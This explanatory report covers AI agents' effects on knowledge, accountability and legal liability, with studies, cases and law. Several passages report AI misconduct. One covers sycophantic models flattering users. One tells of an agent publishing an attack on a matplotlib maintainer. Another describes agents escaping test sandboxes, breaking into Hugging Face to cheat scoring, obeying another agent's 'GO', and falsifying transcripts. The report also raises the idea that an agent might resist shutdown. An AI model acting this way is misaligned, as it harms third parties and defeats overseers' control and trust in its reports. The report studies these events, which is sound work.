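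*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming others. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the sycophantic answers higher and trusted the model more.

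That preference makes the problem hard to fix, because companies train models partly on users' ratings. Companies can correct obvious cases, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but users are less likely to complain about mild sycophancy. A wider choice of models would reduce homogenisation but could make sycophancy worse if people choose the model that agrees with them.

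### Models that learn from models

Language models learn from text on the web, and about a quarter of web pages now contain some AI text. When each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, the models can deteriorate, which is called model collapse. They lose rare information first. If one sentence in 1,000 mentions an unusual dialect, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of missing it. A model trained only on a sample that misses the dialect cannot learn that it exists, and neither can a model trained only on that model's output.

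In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

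Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) explained in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* why human data helps so much. The earlier experiment mostly threw away old data, whereas the real web accumulates it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data adds the same amount of error in every generation, so ten generations produce ten units of error. If new data is added to the old instead, the second generation contributes only a quarter of a unit, the third a ninth, and so on. The total after ten generations is about 1.55 units and can never exceed 1.65. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with text, images and molecules.

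Later theoretical work is less reassuring. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) showed that even a small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows, if developers simply mix it with their other data. In practice, developers filter their data. They also deliberately train on AI-written text, especially in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Models have improved greatly since 2024 even as AI text spread across the web, so a dramatic collapse now looks unlikely. A gradual loss of rare dialects, minority views or obscure facts would be harder to notice, because standard tests rarely cover them.

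Existing human text also doesn't cover new things. A programming tool released next year will have no archive of human questions and answers if programmers ask only their agents. Cornelißen considers it an open question whether models can make up for the missing archive by learning from manuals and code.

Agents can also mislead one another without any training. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent writing a market report reads a fictional story about a company's collapse and reports it as news. Other agents then find the report and repeat it, so a reader who checks several sources would see them all agree.

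### How accurately assistants report the news

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, is the largest test of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common problem was sourcing, with missing, misleading or wrong sources in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

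The broadcasters tested free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, and the companies have since replaced those models with much better ones, so the results are a poor guide to the error rate at the end of 2026. The broadcasters were also judging products that compete with them for readers, and they did not measure how well people understand the news when they only skim headlines.

Sourcing errors matter even when the answer is right, because links are readers' main way to check it. But a Pew Research Center study of 900 Americans' Google searches, which Abu-Fadel cites, found that only 1% ended with a click on a source in an AI Overview. People might check an assistant even less if it made fewer errors, so the remaining errors could spread further before anybody noticed.

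### What would make an agent worth trusting

Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research call a system an epistemic agent if it pursues goals such as finding or organising knowledge without sustained human input, and in doing so changes what other people can know. An agent that runs experiments, reports news or decides which records an archive should keep would qualify, but a search engine that ranks pages would hardly count. The definition doesn't depend on whether the system really has beliefs, because its effects on people are the same either way.

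Marchal and colleagues argue that an epistemic agent would have to be competent, which includes keeping up with events. If it learns there is a new pope, for instance, it should also revise what it says about the Church's positions. It would also have to judge whether other agents are reliable and distinguish established facts from inference and speculation.

The agent's claims would also have to be falsifiable, meaning that somebody could show they were wrong if they were. The agent should be able to state what evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting sources, and what would change its conclusion. Finally, it should admit the limits of its knowledge and revise its views, as an honest and careful person would.

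Falsifiability is the hardest of these to achieve. A model's written reasoning may be a plausible story it produced after reaching its answer some other way. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that long explanations can backfire, because people may ignore them or trust an answer more just because it comes with one. Honesty can also conflict with what users want. Someone who asks about a flat Earth for fun may find constant corrections annoying.

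Besides good agents, the paper proposes signed records of which agents handled a piece of information, and "knowledge sanctuaries", which are protected collections of scientific, historical and cultural material that people have checked. The sanctuaries would preserve human data for readers and future models. Public money for reporters and librarians would do more to keep these collections up to date. The proposals are untested, and signed records could expose people's identities to governments or companies.

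### The case for letting agents read

Without an agent, people often read a social media feed ranked by engagement. An agent could instead choose posts by what its user wants on reflection, such as less outrage or more local news. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 American election campaign, 1,256 users of X installed a browser extension in which a language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards political opponents or support for undemocratic behaviour. Users' feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when the extension moved those posts down the feed for ten days, and colder by a similar amount when it moved them up.

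The effect was small, but the extension worked without the platform's cooperation. Who controls the ranking matters. The maker of a platform agent profits from attention or advertising, so it would have little reason to reduce the time people spend scrolling.

Agents can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading. Few friends or relatives know enough about an obscure theory to answer it so accurately. But the researchers had instructed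 the model to argue against the conspiracy, and the political experiments show that models can also persuade people with inaccurate claims.

An agent that explains difficult material could help people who have no expert to ask. Marchal and colleagues imagine one that accompanies a patient to the doctor, translates the jargon and suggests questions. Whether people learn from such help depends on its design. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam they took without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, but its users did no better on the exam than students who had practised without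 AI.

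## How responsibility is lost between people and agents

An agent that buys, writes or does research for somebody can cause harm that nobody asked for. Other people then want to know what happened and who should answer for it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court, an employer, a parliament or the press. The forum can question and judge the actor, which may then face formal consequences, such as a fine, or informal ones, such as a damaged reputation.

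Accountability does not always fall on the person who is to blame. A minister may have to resign over a mistake by an official they never met, while someone who deserves blame escapes accountability if no forum ever identifies them. Agents can therefore weaken accountability even when it is not hard, in principle, to say who is to blame.

### From a harmful act to a person who answers

A forum can question an agent, but it can't fine or embarrass one, so it has to work back to a person or an organisation. Bovens's definition then turns into a series of steps:

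1. Find the agent and whoever runs it.
2. Get the records of what it did and what instructions it had.
3. Connect the harmful act to a choice that a person made, such as giving the agent access to a bank account.
4. Judge whether that choice was reasonable, given what the person knew or should have known.
5. Impose a consequence, or clear the person.

If each of five steps has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

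Delegation between agents makes every step harder. Suppose an airline's agent rebooks passengers after a cancelled flight. It asks a travel company's agent to find hotels, and that agent asks a third company's agent to book them. The third agent starts several more agents to save time, and one of them posts the passengers' passport numbers on a public website.

When a task passes through a chain of agents, the owner of the website where it ends sees only the last agent's request. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that a service provider sees only what an agent does with its own service, and that there was no way to tell when one agent had created another. The records are also scattered, because each company keeps its own. If each handover independently has a 95% chance of leaving a usable record, a chain of ten handovers has a complete record only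 about 60% of the time.

The human choice behind the leak is also hard to find. Staff at the airline chose the goal and staff at the travel company chose the tools, but the agent that posted the numbers took its instructions from another agent. Each company can argue that it reasonably relied on the next. The last company may be abroad or bankrupt, and shutting down its agent would not necessarily stop the other agents it had started.

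*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes how control shrinks as agents cross between organisations. An organisation that runs all the agents in a system can govern them all. Organisations that share a platform depend on rules they have agreed with each other. The open internet has no common authority, and some risks there are not the responsibility of anyone able to act on them.

Subcontracting caused similar problems long before AI. A homeowner whose builder hires a careless electrician can still complain to the builder. A similar rule could make the airline answer to its passengers whatever happened further down the chain, but the airline still couldn't explain the leak without the other companies' records.

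### Many hands, gaps, crumple zones and evasion

When people say that nobody is responsible for a harm, they may mean any of four things, which need different remedies.

The problem of many hands comes from a 1980 article on public officials by the American political theorist Dennis Thompson. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging individuals by what they contributed, rather than blaming only the person at the top or blaming everybody equally. With AI agents, the contributors may include a model's developer, the company that deploys it and the user. Better records help because they show what each of them did.

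Even a perfect record of an agent's actions would not close the responsibility gap that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. People are normally responsible only for what they can foresee and control to some degree. A machine that keeps learning may act in ways that its maker could not predict and its operator could not prevent. It would be unfair to blame either of them, because nobody did anything wrong.

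The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger, that the wrong person takes the blame. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. An office worker who has to approve 600 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour shift is in a similar position, because they have only 48 seconds for each action but are logged as having approved them all.

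Finally, people may avoid responsibility on purpose. A manager could tell an agent to raise sales by any means, then turn off its reports so that they can deny knowing what it did. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that the word "autonomous" makes this easier. Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers who follow Kant use it for a being that can govern itself by principles it has accepted. Blaming a failure on a system's autonomy sounds like an explanation, but it draws attention away from the people who set the system's permissions and decided to use it. The remedy is to hold people responsible for choosing not to know what their agents do.

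Medsker and Virmani also write that a failure of this kind is "everyone's and no one's", because no individual fully controls what an agent does. They argue, too, that somebody always set the permissions and somebody authorised the launch. If so, most failures are cases of many hands, even though the first claim sounds like a description of a responsibility gap.

### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

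In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, turned it down. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) calls the post a 1,100-word rant meant to shame Shambaugh into accepting the code.

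The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator ran the agent with OpenClaw, a free program, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. When the agent reported that someone had commented, the operator usually told it to respond and not ask. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

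The file that set the agent's personality contained a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God", instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down, and an invitation to edit the file. The operator couldn't say when some of these lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. To show that the last possibility is plausible, he cites an early Tsinghua University study estimating that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Nobody outside could settle the question, because the only activity logs available covered what the agent did on GitHub, the site that hosts the library's code. The operator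 had also switched between several companies' models, so none of those companies saw everything the agent did.

People could therefore find the agent easily, but not its owner. Nobody could verify the operator's explanation, and the public had only a pseudonym to judge. Shambaugh had found clues to the operator's identity but kept them private to avoid a witch hunt. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account soon went quiet. He also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. No other consequence for the operator is known.

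An error in news coverage of the incident shows why it matters to know who is responsible. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* reports that the technology site Ars Technica withdrew its article because it contained quotations that AI had made up. AI produced false statements about somebody in both the incident and the article, but the article's readers knew which publisher to complain to.

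If the agent rewrote its own personality and acted alone, this case comes closer to a responsibility gap than the other one. Even so, the operator had chosen to let it publish without review and told it not to ask. The operator could have foreseen that an agent with strong opinions and orders not to back down might insult a stranger, even without predicting this particular post. The case fits evasion better, because the operator made little effort to find out what the agent was doing and was shielded from blame by anonymity, though they may not have planned it that way.

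### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from the isolated computers on which OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but still joined it.

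Delegation was central to what happened. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to that one agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes another agent that stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then carried on when a different agent posted "GO", as if this were authorisation. An approval normally connects an act to a person's decision, but this one could be traced only to another agent.

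The records were far better than in the matplotlib case. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. But agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently to test a way of fooling the scoring system. The transcripts were also so long that the investigators, who had six days on site, relied on other agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they gave a misleading picture.

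OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. A summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists what they did not examine, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company investigated itself and whether its planned remedies would help. The report therefore explains the agents' actions much better than the human choices that made them possible.

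METR also admits it considered that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. In Bovens's terms, a forum that needs the actor's invitation is a weak one. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page asked for the access and independence that American air-crash investigators have, by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to establish whether training caused the behaviour and whether the remedies address the causes, work that could take weeks or months.

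According to OpenAI's own account, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this earlier activity was, and testing resumed. OpenAI monitored agents' reasoning in much of its other work but not in these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The account does not name anyone who made these decisions.

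This is mostly a problem of many hands. Some people designed the tests, others ran them without monitoring, and others saw a warning that did not reach the right leaders. The warning makes it hard to argue that OpenAI as a whole faced a responsibility gap. There is also no sign of a moral crumple zone, since OpenAI did not publicly blame a junior employee.

California and OpenAI dispute whether there was also evasion. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company knew its models were dangerous and answered subpoenas with little more than public information (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge (Newsday, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

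The consequences so far have fallen on the organisation. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also wrote clearer rules on when staff should escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. Bovens says that one standard answer to the problem of many hands is to treat an organisation as a single actor. The forum then doesn't have to divide up the blame, and the organisation has a reason to find its own weak points. But individual managers may care less about a penalty that shareholders pay.

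### Philosophers who doubt the gap

In both cases people had made choices that others could reasonably criticise, which supports philosophers who think that responsibility gaps are rare or unimportant. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that they exist. He argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, including demanding reasons, criticising and imposing sanctions, which people can extend to new technology. They can question users and developers, and may even hold a machine responsible in limited ways.

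Correcting an agent or shutting it down may prevent another attack, but it would probably not satisfy the victim, who may still want an apology from somebody who could have acted differently. The agent MJ Rathbun published an apology to Shambaugh, but the original attack stayed online.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be so bad. It is hard to say when they occur with today's agents, because everybody who deploys one knows that it may do something unexpected. Others can therefore judge deployers for taking that risk, even if the deployers could not have foreseen the particular harm.

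However, some harm would remain even if everybody behaved well. Suppose developers and users take every reasonable precaution, and the chance of serious harm falls to one in a million tasks. If agents carry out a billion tasks a year, they will cause about 1,000 serious harms for which nobody deserves blame. Society already accepts that medicines injure a few people even when doctors and manufacturers make no mistakes. It can compensate those people and look for safer drugs without finding anybody guilty. This supports Königs's second challenge, as long as somebody still has to explain each harm. People who expect a culprit may also blame whoever is convenient, which turns a gap in blame into a moral crumple zone.

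In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs or fails somebody. A doctor with one donated liver and two dying patients may feel guilty whichever patient gets it. People often cope by pretending the choice was easy or by passing it to somebody else, who then bears the burden. Letting a machine choose could reduce that burden, but only if people accept that nobody is fully responsible for the choice.

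The risk is that organisations will describe ordinary negligence as tragedy. A hospital could reduce this risk by publishing the rule its system follows and answering for it, so that no doctor has to choose between two particular patients. Danaher's argument does not excuse either of the 2026 cases. Reviewing a blog post or monitoring a test would have taken time and money, but it would not have forced anyone to sacrifice one person for another.

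### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information about 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. The table groups some of its findings by what a forum would need to do.

| What a forum needs to do | Findings for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Recognise the agent | 21 have no documented practice of telling people by default that they are AI. 7 publish stable technical details that let websites verify them, and 6 imitate ordinary browser traffic. |
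| See what it did | 10 show detailed records of their actions and reasoning. |
| Judge the developer's care | 25 have no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 have no public information about outside testing. |
| Stop it | 20 have a documented way to pause or stop them. 4 that act autonomously have none. |

Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information about each agent, 240 items in all, and found nothing for 135 of them. They did not test the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A company may do safety tests without publishing them, or tell business customers more than it tells the public, and some products will have changed since 2025. But a victim who has no contract with the developer has only the public information to start from.

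Most agents combine one company's model with another's software. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page calls the result "accountability fragmentation", because no single organisation is clearly responsible. For instance, businesses can build agents with HubSpot Breeze, which uses OpenAI's models. HubSpot can't foresee everything its customers will use the agents for, and the customers can't inspect how the model behaves.

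Agents are easier to trace when only a few companies supply their models, although this concentration may be bad for competition. Nearly all of the 30 agents rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so common standards among three companies could cover most of the market. But if an operator switches between companies' models, as MJ Rathbun's did, each company would still have only part of the record.

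### Identifiers, logs and named owners

An agent identifier shows that an agent is taking part in an interaction, and which agent it is. It could work like a car's number plate, which anybody can read but only certain authorities can match to an owner. ChatGPT Agent already attaches a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a website can confirm where they come from. No other agent in the Index did this. The signature identifies the product but not the user, so OpenAI would have to look up who the user was. In a chain such as the airline's, each agent would also need to pass on the identifier of the agent that called it.

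If an agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records to follow its user from a pharmacy to a bank to a dating site. Using a different code for each site, as personhood credentials do, would prevent this. But somebody would have to hold the list that connects the codes to people, and a government could demand it.

Logs of an agent's activity are most useful if the agent can't alter them. In the OpenAI tests, some agents put false entries into their transcripts as they worked, but METR saw no agent succeed in changing earlier entries during the week it studied. Even an accurate log can be too long for anyone to read. A shorter record of payments, publications, new permissions and work passed to other agents would be easier to check and would reveal less about the user.

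Logs raise bigger privacy problems than identifiers because a personal agent's log can contain a detailed record of somebody's health, money and relationships. Deleting logs after a month would limit the damage from a leak, but some harms take much longer to notice. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that hires staff for a company and evaluates them over the long term. Any bias might become clear only after years, when the early logs would be gone. It would make sense to keep logs longer for agents that make decisions about other people than for agents that plan their users' holidays.

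A named owner is a person who accepts, before anything goes wrong, a duty to explain what an agent does. This helps with the problem of many hands, because the forum knows whom to question first. The owner also has a poor excuse for not knowing what the agent did, since finding out is part of the job. But the owner must have the power to refuse or stop the work. A junior employee who couldn't delay a launch would be a moral crumple zone. OpenAI's new rules go some way towards giving staff this power. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

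None of these measures works well for someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer, because no company issues the identifier or keeps the log, and the owner can delete everything. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could help oversee large deployments, but these companies would not see a single agent running on a home computer.

Websites and banks could still refuse to deal with agents that have no identifier. Some agents would respond by posing as people, so sites would have to check human visitors too, and people with good reasons to stay anonymous would lose some anonymity. That loss may be justified for moving money or changing software that millions of people use, but it would be hard to justify for reading a public page.

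## Who pays when an agent causes harm

A victim who finds an agent's owner is paid only if the owner agrees or a court orders it. Courts order payment only if the claim fits a legal doctrine, and each doctrine requires different proof. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) says liability serves both to compensate people and to make those who build and run agents more careful. A rule can do one without the other, as with a public fund that compensates victims but doesn't make anyone more careful.

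### Four routes to compensation

Suppose a landlord uses an agent to run a block of flats. During a cold spell, the agent turns off the heating to save money, the pipes burst, and water ruins a tenant's furniture and the stock of the shop next door.

The tenant and the shopkeeper could both sue the landlord for negligence. They would have to prove that the landlord owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage that a careful person would have foreseen. The agent's mistake alone wouldn't prove negligence. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI decisions, like human ones, are inherently imperfect, so some harm is inevitable as agents spread. The claimants would need to identify a careless human choice, such as giving the agent control of the boiler without setting a minimum temperature.

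Under product liability, someone harmed by an agent would sue the company that made it. They would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Under strict liability, they wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. In the United States, it is unclear whether software counts as a product. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI includes two counts of product liability and two of negligence. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* calls the product claims the most consequential, because the court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

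If a human caretaker had carelessly turned off the heating, the landlord would be liable as the caretaker's employer, even if the landlord had chosen and supervised the caretaker well. The claimant would have to prove that the caretaker was an employee and committed a legal wrong in the course of the job. Software doesn't fit this doctrine, because only a person can commit the wrong. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The landlord might therefore reduce their liability by replacing the caretaker with an AI agent. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, legal scholars whom Kolt cites, argue that the law should not allow this.

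The tenant also has a contract. If the lease promises heating, the tenant only has to prove that the landlord failed to provide it and that this caused the loss. The shopkeeper has no contract with the landlord, so they cannot make this claim. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* illustrates a similar problem with relying on contracts, using the example of an AI sales agent that defames another business while trying to win a customer. Contracts can also work against the victim, since software companies often use them to limit what they owe customers.

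### Borrowing from the law of agency

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as brokers and estate agents. Kolt uses it to understand the problems of AI agents, without claiming that courts should apply it to them directly. Both human and AI agents may know more than those they act for, have to interpret vague instructions, may serve somebody else's interests, and may delegate work.

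Agency law addresses each of these problems. Human agents must tell their principals important facts, interpret instructions reasonably, and act loyally. They can usually appoint a subagent only in an emergency or if they have reason to think the principal consents. A developer could build this last rule into an AI agent, so that it could not give a customer's passport details to another company's agent without permission. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) emphasises that agency law also covers the people an agent deals with.

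The analogy with human agents fails when something goes wrong. The threat of losing money, a licence or their freedom keeps many brokers honest, but an AI agent does not value any of these by default. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who objects that programming agents to care about their own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Many failures also come from incompetence, and no reward or punishment will help an agent that misunderstands an unfamiliar task. Legal penalties therefore have to fall on people and companies.

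Agency law could also discourage those people from supervising an AI agent. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has, so an owner might escape liability by leaving the agent unsupervised. Kolt suggests considering instead who was best able to prevent the harm and who has the resources to put it right. In the heating case, that might be the software company if its tests had shown that the agent ignored the weather, or the landlord if they had turned off a safety setting.

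Kolt finds another rule more useful, under which principals are liable for their own negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent. It would cover a landlord who bought an obviously unsuitable agent. But it applies only to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behaviour is hard to predict. Kolt also warns against simply copying the higher standard of care that applies to human specialists. Rich companies such as OpenAI and Google might then leave specialist agents to smaller companies that make less safe ones.

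### What a small firm expects to pay

Small companies may also be unable to pay for the harm they cause. If a firm's agent has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $100,000. A firm that always had to pay in full would take the full $100,000 into account. But a firm with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than $1 million, so it expects to pay $10,000. If victims trace only half of such harms to the firm, it expects to pay $5,000.

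The table shows how much each firm would save with a safeguard that halved the chance of harm to 0.5%.

| Firm | Expected payment without the safeguard | Expected payment with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, always traced | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Has $1 million, always traced | $10,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Has $1 million, traced half the time | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |

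If the safeguard costs $20,000, it is a good investment for society, because it prevents $50,000 of expected harm. The first firm would buy it. The third would be $17,500 worse off if it did, so it has a financial reason not to.

Courts could make up for poor tracing by awarding double damages. A rich firm that victims traced half the time would then expect to pay the full $100,000 again. Double damages would not affect a firm that already couldn't pay single damages. Better identifiers and logs would help with tracing, but they would raise the third firm's expected payment only to $10,000. A large company could deliberately limit what victims can collect by running its riskiest agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

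The table is based on strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, a careful firm pays nothing. If a court would accept the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would save the third firm its whole expected payment of $5,000, rather than the $2,500 it would save under strict liability. The firm would then buy a safeguard that cost $4,000, which it would not do under strict liability. But negligence has this effect only if the court can tell how careful the firm was.

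The table omits other reasons for firms to be careful, such as keeping their customers. These reasons are weakest when nobody can trace the harm to its source.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It explicitly counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

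Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company then has to disprove it. This could help people harmed by an agent whose workings only its maker can examine.

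A company remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might help the makers of agents, because agents sometimes behave in ways that surprise experts. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's guide, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

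The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and damage to private property or data. The tenant could claim for the furniture, but the shopkeeper could not claim for the stock, because it was purely for business. A person who lost a job or paid too much because of an agent could not claim under the directive for that loss alone.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By about September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and twelve others had drafts, according to Reed Smith and the Drug & Device Law Blog (2026). In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't sue a private company under the directive itself, although courts should interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

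The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over somebody's fault rather than a defective product. The directive would have set common rules on disclosing information and on who has to prove what (Council of the European Union, 2024). In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A shopkeeper who sues a landlord for negligence therefore has to rely on national rules of proof, which vary between countries.

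### Blaming the machine

Some defendants have tried to blame the AI system itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, as Darrow's *The Agentic Liability Shift* recounts.

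A small-claims tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Darrow, a legal technology company, reads the decision too broadly when it concludes that a promise by a company's AI binds the company. Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal, but the case shows that ordinary negligence law can deal with a chatbot's mistake.

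California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars anybody who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that somebody else was partly at fault.

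The statute removes an excuse but doesn't create a new right to sue. Claimants would still have to prove negligence, which an analysis for the California Legislature (2025) describes as a lack of "ordinary care or skill" under the state's general rule. A Californian landlord could not defend a claim by saying that the agent chose to turn off the heating, but could still argue that no reasonable person would have expected it to. The responsibility gap may therefore persist where defendants can argue that the harm was not foreseeable.

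### Suing the supplier

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools, which many employers use, discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. Workday was not the company considering whether to hire him. Discrimination law mainly covers employers, but it also covers their agents. In 2024 the court accepted that Workday could be an agent because its customers had plausibly delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to it, as the law firm Akin explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*.

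The "agent" in this ruling is Workday, not its software. The court relied heavily on how much of the decision Workday had automated, so the software's greater autonomy strengthened the case against the company. Oliver worried about the opposite, that owners could escape liability by giving up control.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim. It rejected Workday's objection that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, and treated the use of the company's recommendation system as a "unified policy", according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Workday also argued, HR Dive reports, that federal law does not protect job applicants from practices that treat everybody alike but disadvantage older people, but the court rejected this too. In June 2026 the court ruled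 that Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

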